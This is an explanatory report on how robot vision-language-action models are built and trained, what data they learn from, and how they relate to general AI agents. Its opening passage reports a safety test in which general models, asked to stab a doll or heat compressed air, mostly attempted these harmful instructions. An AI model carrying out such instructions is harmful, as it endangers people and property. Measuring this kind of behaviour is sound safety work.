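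Robocurve has also compared general models with a VLA on real arms, in a safety test called RoboHarm. Each model was tested 20 times on each of five dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of compressed air on a stove. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of the trials and completed about 60%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, the VLA, refused none but completed only 6%. Leong's *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (2026) and Ifeng's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) covered the results.

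The test was meant to measure willingness to cause harm, but the results also depended on skill. One instruction was to stab the thing that was not bread, so the model had to work out which object that was. Developers are unlikely to have trained MolmoAct2 on such requests, and Astra's general knowledge probably gave it a large advantage. The comparison is therefore good evidence that general ability can carry over to real robots when a task is unfamiliar and doesn't require much precision. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs that a developer could train a VLA to do in advance.

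Speed is still a serious limitation. Astra averaged 8.7 seconds per answer on Li and colleagues' picture questions, compared with 0.28 seconds for the much less accurate Qwen model. At Astra's pace, a robot that needed 30 decisions to clear one plate would spend more than four minutes waiting for answers. Huxiu reports that when someone tried to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted only about five seconds because the model could not keep up.

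## How robots learn to handle objects

VLAs work much faster than general language models such as GPT-6 Astra because developers build them specifically to move robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the design back less than four years, to a model called RT-2.

A VLA gets much of its knowledge of objects from pictures and text on the internet, but it has to learn movement from other data, which is scarce. Researchers disagree about how much of this data robots need and how fast anyone can collect it. If collection is slow, robots could lag far behind agents even with good enough designs.

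### From camera image to movement

The company Physical Intelligence built a VLA that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in detail. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. About four billion belong to Gemma 3, a ready-made image-and-text model. Another 860 million form the "action expert", a smaller network that produces movements. To put a plate in a bin of dirty dishes, the system goes through four steps:

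1. The image-and-text model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with some earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction.
2. It converts all this into lists of numbers that represent the scene and the task.
3. The action expert uses these numbers to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 small movements.
4. A simple controller drives the motors through the first 15 or 25 movements, and the model then predicts a new chunk from fresh images.

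Most of the robots in these tests make 50 movements a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot uses 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it before switching to the next, which the model can compute while the arm is still moving. Ai and colleagues also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training so that the robot would still move smoothly when a new chunk came late.

Chunks also limit how much small errors build up. If a gripper drifts a few millimetres off course, its camera may show a view that never appeared in training, and the next movement may be worse. A policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong like this. But the robot may take half a second to respond if a glass starts to tip just after a chunk begins.

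RT-2 expressed its movements as text, the way a language model writes words. According to Kadam and Parsa, this is slow and works poorly for fast, dexterous motion, so leading systems now usually have an action expert. But an untrained expert can damage the larger image-and-text model, because training on the expert's early errors also changes the parameters that store information about objects. Ai and colleagues prevented this by stopping the expert's corrections from reaching the image-and-text model, which they trained on a simplified record of the movements instead.

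Most recent VLAs have only three to seven billion parameters, partly because they have to run quickly. Improvements in the much larger models behind software agents therefore don't reach them automatically. Developers have to build new VLAs from better small models, or have a large model give the VLA instructions.

### Learning from demonstrations

Training usually starts with imitation of teleoperated demonstrations. It adjusts the model so that it would be more likely to make the same movements as the operator. Ai and colleagues state the objective in a form that can be simplified to:

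maximise E[log p(A | o, c; θ)]

Here A is the chunk of movements in the recording, o is what the robot had recently sensed, and c is the context, such as the instruction. The model's parameters are θ, and p is the probability that the model gives to A when it receives o and c. E is the average over all the recorded examples. Training changes only θ. The logarithm heavily penalizes the model for giving a probability near zero to a movement that a person made.

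There is often more than one good movement. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a jug and half around the right. A model that learned the average of their movements would hit the jug. Many VLAs avoid this through flow matching, which teaches the model to turn random noise into a plausible movement. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, use a version in which training first mixes a recorded chunk A with random numbers ε:

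N = (1 − τ)A + τε

N is the noisy chunk, and τ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the amount of noise. At 0, N is the recorded movement, and at 1 it is pure noise. For example, if one number in A is a movement of 10 mm, the random number is −6 mm and τ is 0.25, the noisy value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−6) = 6 mm. The network has to work out from the 6, the value of τ and the scene that the original was 10. In its simplest form, the training objective is:

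minimise E[‖f(N, τ, o, c; θ) − A‖²]

The function f gives the network's estimate of the original chunk, and the double bars denote its distance from A. E now averages over the random noise and the values of τ as well as the recordings. This objective only approximates the one based on probability, but it is much easier to compute.

When the robot acts, the network starts with pure noise because there is no recorded chunk to recover. It refines the noise in several rounds, five for π0.7. Different random starts may lead to the route left of the jug or the route right of it, so the robot can follow either one without averaging them.

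### Learning from mistakes

A policy that copies people will also copy their hesitations and fumbles. Reinforcement learning can improve it using the results of the robot's own attempts. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which first trains a network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. It then estimates each movement's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things went than predicted. The policy learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and experts' corrections, and the advantage determines which movements it favors. Robots trained with RECAP folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

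π0.7 uses a simpler idea to learn from good and bad attempts together. Each recording comes with labels for its length, its quality on a scale of one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot has to do a real task, its instructions ask for a fast attempt of quality five with no mistakes. The model can thus learn what a dropped shirt looks like without learning to drop shirts.

Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training eight models, with and without the labels, on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the folding data or on all of it. Models trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added worse demonstrations, whereas for models trained without the labels, more data could make performance worse. Cheap, imperfect recordings are therefore more useful than they once seemed, which matters when data is scarce.

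### World action models

A standard VLA predicts movements directly from the current scene, while a world action model also predicts how the scene will change. To pick up a plate, a world action model might generate images of the gripper closing on the rim and the plate rising, then work out which movements would produce those images.

The advantage is that ordinary video can teach the first part. A film of someone clearing a table shows how plates move when someone lifts them, even though it records no motor commands. The main disadvantage is the time needed to generate video while the robot is working. Some models reduce the computation by predicting a compressed description of the future scene, which leaves out irrelevant details such as the pattern on the tablecloth.

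π0.7 is a compromise between the two designs. A separate model, which its developers built from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, draws what the cameras should see at the end of the current step. It produces new pictures at least every four seconds, while the VLA continues to control the arm. Ai and colleagues found that the VLA learned much faster with such pictures, because it only had to find the movements that connected the present view to the future one.

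The pictures also helped when an instruction contradicted the robot's training data, in which robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the pictures were critical to success. This gives some support to LeCun's argument that a machine should predict the results of its actions, although the same system could do many other tasks without the pictures.

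### Goldberg's data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate of how far robot data lags behind text and images. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large image-and-text model. The largest reported robot dataset contained about one year of recordings, collected by many robots and operators in under a year. If robots added one year of recordings per year, they would need another 100,000 years to catch up.

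That is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 65,536 = 131,071). The time needed to close the gap depends much more on the growth rate than on the gap's current size.

The estimate also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. A VLA starts with a model that can already recognize a plate, so it doesn't have to learn this from robot recordings. But an hour of robot data may teach less than an hour of reading, since a robot that folds the same towel all afternoon produces hours of nearly identical recordings. Nobody knows how many years of data a general-purpose robot would need. Goldberg accepts that enough data will eventually produce one and questions only how long that will take.

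Teleoperation gives the most directly useful data because it records both what the robot saw and exactly how it moved. But it requires a robot and a skilled person for every hour of recording. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data for π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. Another model, LingBot-VLA, kept improving as its developers increased its data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. One way to reduce these demands is to record demonstrations without a robot. For *RDT2*, researchers collected over 10,000 hours of household demonstrations with a hand-held device that people could take into many different settings.

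### Learning from video of people

Video of people at work is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, though only part of it shows people handling things. It is hard to recover the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from flat images, and Goldberg did not expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

Researchers have since found that less exact hand movements can still be useful. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model to predict people's wrist and hand movements, using 20,854 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. The better the model became at this, the better it did on a real robot after further training.

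However, a robot may need varied experience of its own before it can learn from people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes tests of whether robots could learn things shown only in videos of people. In one test, robots had already learned to place eggs in cartons, but only the videos showed how to sort the eggs by colour. The researchers treated people as another type of robot and trained a model on both kinds of data. The robot learned the sorting rule only when its earlier training had been diverse enough. This suggests that video of people can supplement robot data but not fully replace it.

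The robot company Figure is collecting such video on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning and working. The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours (4.9 years) each day. At that rate, Figure would match Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 56 years. With the hundredfold increase it is aiming for, it would need less than seven months.

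These figures cover all uploads, including the poor, fraudulent or repetitive clips that Figure later removes. The videos also contain no robot movements and don't record how hard a hand pressed. They are still varied. According to Figure, 1,000 hours of the collection include 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments.

### Simulation works better for legs than for hands

A simulator can produce data faster than people can. Figure trained its humanoids' controller for balance and whole-body movement entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments in parallel. It then moved the controller directly to real robots, where it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

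The same approach has been less successful for manipulation. When a robot walks, the most important thing to simulate is its own body, which engineers can measure once. Its feet touch the ground in only a few places, and if one lands a centimetre off target, the robot can usually correct its balance on the next step. Training can also include many kinds of ground, so that the robot learns a way of walking that doesn't depend on exact friction.

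A robot hand has to deal with a different object every time. Goldberg explains that the success of a grasp depends on changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. These are very hard to measure or calculate. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A grasp that looks realistic in simulation can therefore fail on a real table.

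Simulation is still useful for the parts of manipulation that depend less on contact. About 7,000 of the 9,844 hours of robot data used to train CogACT2 came purely from simulators, and the model performed well on three real robots after further training. It also learned from real robots and video of people, so its success doesn't show how much the simulated hours contributed.

CogACT2's developers also turned still photographs into training data. Their software estimated the three-dimensional layout of a scene and calculated where a gripper should go to carry out an instruction. Adding this data improved the model significantly. Liang and colleagues point out that the data contains only geometry, so a robot can learn from it where to reach for a cup but not whether the grasp would hold.

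### Data from robots at work

Goldberg's answer is to put robots to work on narrow jobs and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has machines that sort packages. They drop one a few times an hour, and a person helps. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages. This produced 200,000 hours (about 22 years) of data, according to a notice from MIT LIDS, a laboratory that hosted a talk by Goldberg. That is far more than the teleoperated datasets of 10,000 or 20,000 hours.

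Robots have to be reliable before anyone will buy them. Goldberg therefore recommends combining learned models with older engineering methods, such as calculating an arm's path from its geometry. Once the robots are at work, the data they collect can improve them and help them learn related jobs. Ambi's machines, for example, moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

To collect 100,000 years of data in five years, companies would need 20,000 robots working around the clock, which is encouraging because they already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands. But the data would be only as varied as the robots' jobs. Even 100,000 years of handling parcels would teach a robot little about handling wine glasses, and robots can't collect much data in homes until they are good enough for people to want them there. Goldberg's route therefore suggests that robots will spread gradually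 from one job to similar ones and reach homes late.

The table compares the amounts of data, counting a year as 24 hours a day.

| Kind of data | Example | Amount | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | π0 | About 10,000 hours (1.1 years) | Needs a robot and an operator for every hour |
| Hand-held device | *RDT2* | Over 10,000 hours (1.1 years) | Has to transfer to a robot's own arm |
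| Video of people | *EgoScale* | 20,854 hours (2.4 years) | No robot movements |
| Video of people | Figure's Index | 43,200 hours uploaded a day (4.9 years) | No robot movements, and filtering removes some of it |
| Simulation | CogACT2 | About 7,000 hours (0.8 years) | Inaccurate contact and friction |
| Working robots | Ambi Robotics | 200,000 hours (22 years) | Little variety in the tasks |

### Doing tasks that were not in the data

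A home robot will constantly meet things it has not practised. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The company's later tests of π0.7 give some of the best evidence about how far training carries over.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks that were in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar ones with a robot that had never done them, it usually succeeded 60 to 80% of the time. For example, it could scoop rice into a cooker and wipe a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected data for either task.

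In the hardest test of whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different robot, it had to fold a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms. Its laundry data came mostly from smaller, lighter robots, and none came from these arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and had also never folded a shirt with them. It also used a technique better suited to the large arms than the one in its data. People had tilted the small gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 lowered the large one straight down.

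Longer tasks were harder. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. It needed a person to talk it through steps such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then trained another model on records of this coaching so that it could give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person. This is an easy way to teach a robot a new task, and a language model might well take over the coaching. The method works only if the robot can already perform each step.

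Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks were new. Their dataset is so large that it may contain similar skills under other names, and similar appliances did appear in the video of people and in data from outside the company. Success at "unseen" tasks may therefore partly reflect familiar movements applied to a new object. That would matter little to a customer whose chores resemble the training data, but it makes the results a poor guide to how well the robot would do other jobs.

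The Toyota Research Institute ran a more tightly controlled comparison in 2025. It trained some policies on many tasks before training them further on one, and trained others on that one task from scratch. The evaluators ran the trials in random order and did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The pretrained policies were more successful, coped better with changed conditions, and could learn a new task with a third to a fifth of the data. This is good evidence that experience carries over, but the benefit came after training on the task itself. A robot would still need demonstrations of each new job, but it would need fewer, which would make it cheaper to prepare.

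Transfer has proved fragile in other tests. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. The VLA MolmoAct2 did much worse on altered LIBERO-PRO tasks than on the originals. CogACT2 scored 74.0% on simulated two-handed tasks in randomised scenes when it had trained only on tidy ones, and 95.3% when its training also included randomised scenes. Most of its failures in the first case evidently came from conditions it had not seen in training.

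Web data helps with only part of this problem. In tests of π0.5, data from other robots and places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped the robot deal with objects missing from its robot data, and did not have a statistically significant effect on overall success. Better image-and-text models may therefore help a robot recognise an unfamiliar object without making it much better at handling it.

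### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure ran the largest test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. On September 17, Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set its robots to work there with no new training. These were real homes, unlike the film sets Brooks complained about. Adcock also posted four hours of video.

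The robots used a model called Helix 2.5 and had three chores: tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, described the rules in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"*. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Robots got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety even once. Staff and an AI model checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for the three chores.

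Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The success rate was 9% for a second model that had the same design and training on the chores but had not first learned from Index, Figure's collection of human video. ifanr reports that the evaluation was blind, which makes it less likely that the testers favoured one model.

This is strong evidence that video of people can help a robot in places it has never been. Everything else about the two models was the same, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But the 9% model was a weak baseline because it started the chore training with random parameters, whereas Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, had started from a pretrained image-and-text model. The comparison therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not whether it is better than the pretraining most VLAs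 get, or how well the two would work together.

Helix 2.5 learned from Index alone, without building on an existing image-and-text model, so its success owes little to the progress in language models that produced software agents. Binder and Isola could reply that folding a towel requires hardly any reasoning, and that a language model would be more useful for deciding which chore to do. Even so, the result suggests that robots could improve a great deal through their own kind of data, at a pace largely independent of agents.

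Figure calls this "zero-shot" performance, which can be misleading. As PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains, the homes and objects were new, but the model had already trained on the chores. Figure had adapted it into three policies, one for each chore, using data from other places. Index also contained the chores, though none made up more than 1.9% of it. Since 1.9% of a single day's uploads is about 820 hours, that share could still be a lot of practice.

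The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark reported harsher criticism in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). According to the headline, others in the industry say the model can't generalise at all. That goes too far, since Helix 2.5 completed whole chores in homes it had never entered. But a robot that can make any bed and can't clear a table has generalised only across places and objects, not yet across tasks. Figure did not test Helix 2.5 on a chore it had never learned.

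The comparison with Helix 02 may matter more for cost. Figure had trained Helix 02 on data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often across 30 new homes as Helix 02 had in one familiar place, with half as much data on the chores. A company that had to record data in every customer's home could never serve millions of them, and Helix 2.5 removes that obstacle for the three chores. The robot still failed in 44% of trials, and it was slow. Zhidx's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which it took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

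### How much more data will help

Figure says Helix 2.5 improved predictably with more Index data, much as language models do with more text. Several other groups have found similar patterns, and most of them suggest that the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

Fanqi Lin and colleagues used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials to study this. Performance rose steadily as they added new places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually contributed little, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. Variety also mattered in tests of π0.7. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Ten thousand more hours of data from one laboratory would therefore close less of Goldberg's gap than one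 would expect from the number of hours.

In *EgoScale*, the model's error at predicting hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours therefore helped about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, but required twice as many new hours. If this pattern holds, progress will slow unless researchers collect video at an ever faster rate.

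Every half day or so, Figure's app receives as much video as *EgoScale* used. Doubling that amount ten times would require about 21 million hours, or about 16 months of uploads at the current rate, if all of it were usable. The quantity of video may therefore stop being the main obstacle within a few years. But accuracy at predicting hand movements is only a proxy for how well a robot does a job, and researchers have checked the connection for only a few tasks. The proxy is most likely to fail for tasks that depend on force, such as pushing a plug into a tight socket, because a camera records where the hand went but not how hard it pushed.

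## Whether agents and robots are being developed together

Helix 2.5 owes little to language models, but most robot models have something in common with software agents. The connection can take three forms:

- Shared foundations: developers use the same methods for both, such as the transformer, or build a robot model from a pretrained model made for another purpose.
- A layered system: a slow reasoning model decides what to do, and a separate, faster policy moves the robot.
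- A single model: developers train one model both to use computers and to control motors.

Progress in agents reaches robots differently in each case. With shared foundations, a robot benefits only after someone builds a new robot model from the improved general one. In a layered system, a better reasoning model can immediately improve the robot's plans, but not its grip. With a single model, the robot's model would include every improvement, although getting better at programming wouldn't necessarily make it better at grasping.

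### Putting away a watering can

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sells the best-documented layered system. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that can follow the instruction "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. A VLA called Gemini Robotics 2 controls the whole body, "from feet to fingertips". Above it, developers can add Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), which plans and supervises. The two would divide the job roughly like this:

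1. The reasoning model receives the request and live video of the room. It splits the job into steps: go to the table, pick up the can, go to the shelves, put the can in the green bin.
2. It calls the VLA as a tool, much as a software agent calls a search engine, and sends it one step as a short instruction.
3. The VLA carries out the step in chunks of movement, using new camera images for each chunk.
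4. The reasoning model keeps watching the video. If the can slips, it can tell the VLA to try again. If the step is finished, it sends the next one.

The layers work at very different speeds. If the chore took 40 seconds and the VLA worked at the same pace as π0.7, the reasoning model might send four instructions while the VLA produced 80 to 130 chunks and the robot made 2,000 movements. A two-second delay before each instruction would add eight seconds to the job, while the same delay before each chunk would add at least 160 seconds. A layered system can therefore use a reasoning model that is far too slow to control the arm directly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says the model can also think about the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

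*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists systems that pass down pixel coordinates, points in three-dimensional space, or masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to an object, instead of sentences. If there are two watering cans on the table, a mask can show which one the robot should pick up, while "pick up the watering can" is ambiguous. In other designs, such as Nvidia's GR00T N1, the slow layer sends the fast layer lists of numbers that no person can read. Kadam and Parsa call these dual systems, and note that developers train both layers together. The numbers may carry more detail than a sentence, but the joint training means engineers can't simply replace the slow layer with a better language model.

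Information also has to travel up to the main agent. In *EMERGE-Policy* (2026), the main agent never receives the raw camera images. A second agent finds the objects and sends it a compact description of the scene, so that it isn't overloaded with data. But the main agent can't act on anything the description leaves out. For instance, the vision software sometimes failed to find a brown bottle of barbecue sauce, and the researchers had to supplement the software with a program that reconstructs the scene's geometry.

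A supervising model is most useful for detecting failures. Google DeepMind's smaller VLA, On-Device 2, succeeded 75.6% of the time on tasks with a type of robot that was new to it. At that rate, the robot would finish a chore of three such steps only 43% of the time. Retrying each failed step once would raise this to 83%, if failures did no damage, the tries were independent and the supervising model detected every failure.

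It would not spot them all. Hansen and Xu tested whether ER 2 could tell from video how far a task had progressed, on a five-level scale. It was right 57.4% of the time, more often than its competitors. It was much better at identifying a particular moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 50 ml a second, stopping that late would put about 50 ml too much in the cup.

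### Who builds what

Google uses its general models with robots in several ways. One is as the base for its robot planner, which it rebuilds as newer models appear. Its ER 2 planner derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extra training on physical reasoning, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). The previous version, released three months earlier, started from Gemini 3.0 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, 2026).

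The VLAs that move the robot are separate models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) says the on-device model derives from Gemma, a family of models small enough to run on the robot. The newest VLA in the Gemini Robotics line is version 2.5. Parada (2026) introduced it on November 10, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, as the company's most capable VLA.

ER 2 is also the closest model in the line to a single model for both agents and robots. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists directing robots, computer use and running code among the model's abilities. However, developers who want fast responses to live video have to use the streaming version, which does not support computer use or running code. Both versions output only text, so a separate system has to move the robot.

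Google's main general model, Gemini 4 Argon, can also direct robots. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows it using an arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside. Argon chose from ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "move until contact", and checked a new camera image after each turn. The robot experiments described so far for OpenAI and Anthropic also used the companies' general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude.

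Amazon keeps the two kinds of work apart. Its Frontier AI & Robotics laboratory built FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model meant as a base for robot systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) explains that about 60 billion of these parameters belong to a transformer divided into "experts", only some of which are active at a time. The rest convert images into a form the transformer can use and back again. FAR-1 handles text, images, depth maps and masks, and can predict how a scene will change. It scored 58.1 at outlining objects named in ordinary language, against 54.1 for SAM 3, Meta's specialist model for outlining objects.

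A different group at Amazon, Frontier Model Research, released a model called Ergo on December 1. Amazon (2026) describes it as a model for software engineering and agents, and reports tests of coding and office automation. Improving Ergo would not automatically improve FAR-1, though the two groups could be sharing methods and computers without saying so.

Specialist robot companies vary in what they build their models from. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 from Gemma 3, so it depends on Google's general research despite being a separate company. Figure instead trained Helix 2.5 from human video alone. Generalist also relies on physical data. It says its GEN-1.5 model can pick up a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration, and attributes this to pretraining on large-scale physical experience.

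Other companies have moved into robotics from image and video generation. Black Forest Labs, known for its image generators, adapted its FLUX 3 model into a world action model with seven billion parameters, and Runway adapted a video generator in the same way to make *Praxis-1*. Nvidia built Cosmos 3 from the start to handle action as well as video, images, audio and text. According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, developers can adapt the model to their own robots or run a small version on the robot itself.

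In China, Alibaba develops both the general Qwen models and Qwen-VLA, which Kadam and Parsa cite as one of the first VLAs to combine manipulation with navigation. Qwen-VLA's training included 7.2 million simulated robot attempts. The electronics company Xiaomi has put more effort into real data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports training a VLA on over 100,000 hours of demonstrations, roughly ten times as much as Physical Intelligence used for π0. People recorded these demonstrations with hand-held grippers in many places.

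| Developer | Model used with robots | Relation to a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Robotics ER 2, for planning | Derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Google | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for movement | Derives from Gemma |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | The general model itself |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | The general model itself |
| Anthropic | Claude | The general model itself |
| Amazon | FAR-1 | Separate from Ergo, its agent model |
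| Nvidia | Policies based on Cosmos 3 | Derive from a model of video, text and action |
| Physical Intelligence | π0.7 | Derives from Google's Gemma 3 |
| Figure | Helix 2.5 | Separate |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Action | Derives from its image and video model |
| Alibaba | Qwen-VLA | Derives from an image-and-text model |

None of these is both a leading software agent and a policy fast enough to control a humanoid's whole body. General models that control a robot by themselves are slow or depend on ready-made movements, and the fast models were built for robots. At present, the two fields are connected mostly through the layered design and shared foundations.

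### How much agents help robots

The clearest benefit is to planning. Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with ER 1.6 as supervisors of a simulated robot, a real robot with a VLA, and a robot that a person controlled remotely. ER 2 did better in all three cases. The human-operated case is the most informative because a skilled person can carry out almost any sensible instruction, so a difference in results most likely comes from the instructions. But Google changed both the robot-specific training and the underlying general model, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

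General models are getting better at the kind of reasoning a planner needs. In the tests collected in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on spatial reasoning about flat images, about the same as people, who scored 95.8. It scored 89.6 on problems involving three dimensions or several views, where people were still ahead. Argon answered 87% of the questions correctly on ERQA, a test of physical and spatial problems. Rao reports that this is the best score of any leading general model. These tests consist of questions about a scene, so they measure whether a model could tell a robot where to reach, but they provide little evidence about how well the robot would grasp the object.

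Precise perception has improved less evenly. In the same comparison, the best general model scored 7.9 points lower than a specialised one at outlining objects in video. A robot needs precise outlines to pick up a plate without also gripping the edge of the table, which is a good reason for Amazon to build a separate model.

Reasoning can also improve a policy's movements. In an experiment that Kadam and Parsa review, researchers trained a VLA called OpenVLA to write out a plan before acting, including the next subtask and the positions of the gripper and the objects. Its success rate rose by 28 percentage points with no additional robot data. This seems to conflict with Berman and colleagues' finding that more reasoning made little difference to most scores. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenVLA learned to connect its written reasoning with particular movements, while the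 general models had no such training. If so, reasoning helps a robot once its model has been trained to relate words to motion, which still requires robot data.

Agents may help robots more by doing the work of robotics engineers. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to use a robot arm on a fryer with a pull-out drawer. The agent started without a model of the fryer, but about 90 minutes into the session it had worked out the shape from its own observations and written a simple geometric model, with cylinders for the body and drawer and boxes for the handle. It used this model to check that its planned movements wouldn't make the arm hit the fryer, the table or the cameras. The finished program was about 1,500 lines long and used no pretrained vision model.

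Ninety minutes is a long time to spend on one fryer, and a program written for its cylinders and handle won't work on a toaster. But the agent could write another program for the toaster overnight, while an engineer would have to be paid to do it. Whether this approach is practical for many appliances depends mostly on how often the agent's first program works without someone standing by to intervene.

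Simulation could reduce that problem. In another of Rao's examples, Argon had to use a robot dog with an arm to put soda cans in a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a simulated copy of the bin and practised balancing the robot on three legs before the real one stepped on the pedal. The cans ended up in the bin, but a video of a success does not show how many attempts failed. The approach suits a pedal, which moves in one simple way, much better than it would suit a bag of rice, because contact with the bag is hard to simulate.

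Rao also suggests using Argon to label recordings of robots with estimates of how far each task had progressed at each moment. Similar labels let π0.7 learn from clumsy demonstrations. If a general model can add reliable labels cheaply, developers could use many recordings that they now throw away. ER 2 scored 57.4% on judging progress, which suggests that such labels were still rough in July.

### Where the two fields pull apart

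Training a general model to produce movements can damage it. Physical Intelligence avoided this with π0.7, but developers who avoid the damage still have to choose which abilities to keep. Google's On-Device 2 outputs only movements, so it can't explain what it is doing or search for a manual. Google lists unfamiliar tasks among its weaknesses and recommends putting a reasoning model above it for safety, since a model trained only to move has little basis for refusing a dangerous request.

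Some companies doubt that models related to language models are the right starting point for robots. 1X (2026), a maker of home robots, argues that image-and-text models learn to describe what is in a picture but not how the scene will change, so developers need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to compensate. Nvidia makes a similar case for video models, because what a model learns about falling and sliding should apply to objects that were not in its training data. That is true up to a point, but soft objects such as towels fall differently from rigid ones such as plates.

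Nvidia has some evidence for its view. With the same training method, data and computing power, starting from Cosmos 3 raised the success rate on RoboLab, a set of simulated tasks, from 28.1% to 36.8%, though the robot still failed nearly two-thirds of the time. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports a new record on RoboLab's public leaderboard, with a model less than half the size of the previous best open model.

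If video models turn out to be the better foundation for robots, robots and software agents will benefit from different parts of AI research. A breakthrough in video generation could then improve robots without improving software agents, and better coding agents would help robots mainly by doing the engineering work. Agents' programming scores would be a poor basis for forecasting progress in robots, because they measure progress in a different line of research.

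Black Forest Labs also says that the leading reasoning models plan and generalise well but are too slow and too large for practical robot control. FAR-1 suggests this limit may not be permanent. It has about ten times as many parameters as a typical VLA, yet Amazon says it can produce a 34-token answer within 200 milliseconds of receiving a new image. Five answers a second would be too slow to keep a humanoid upright if each were a single motor command, but would be enough if each contained a chunk of movements or if a small policy handled balance.

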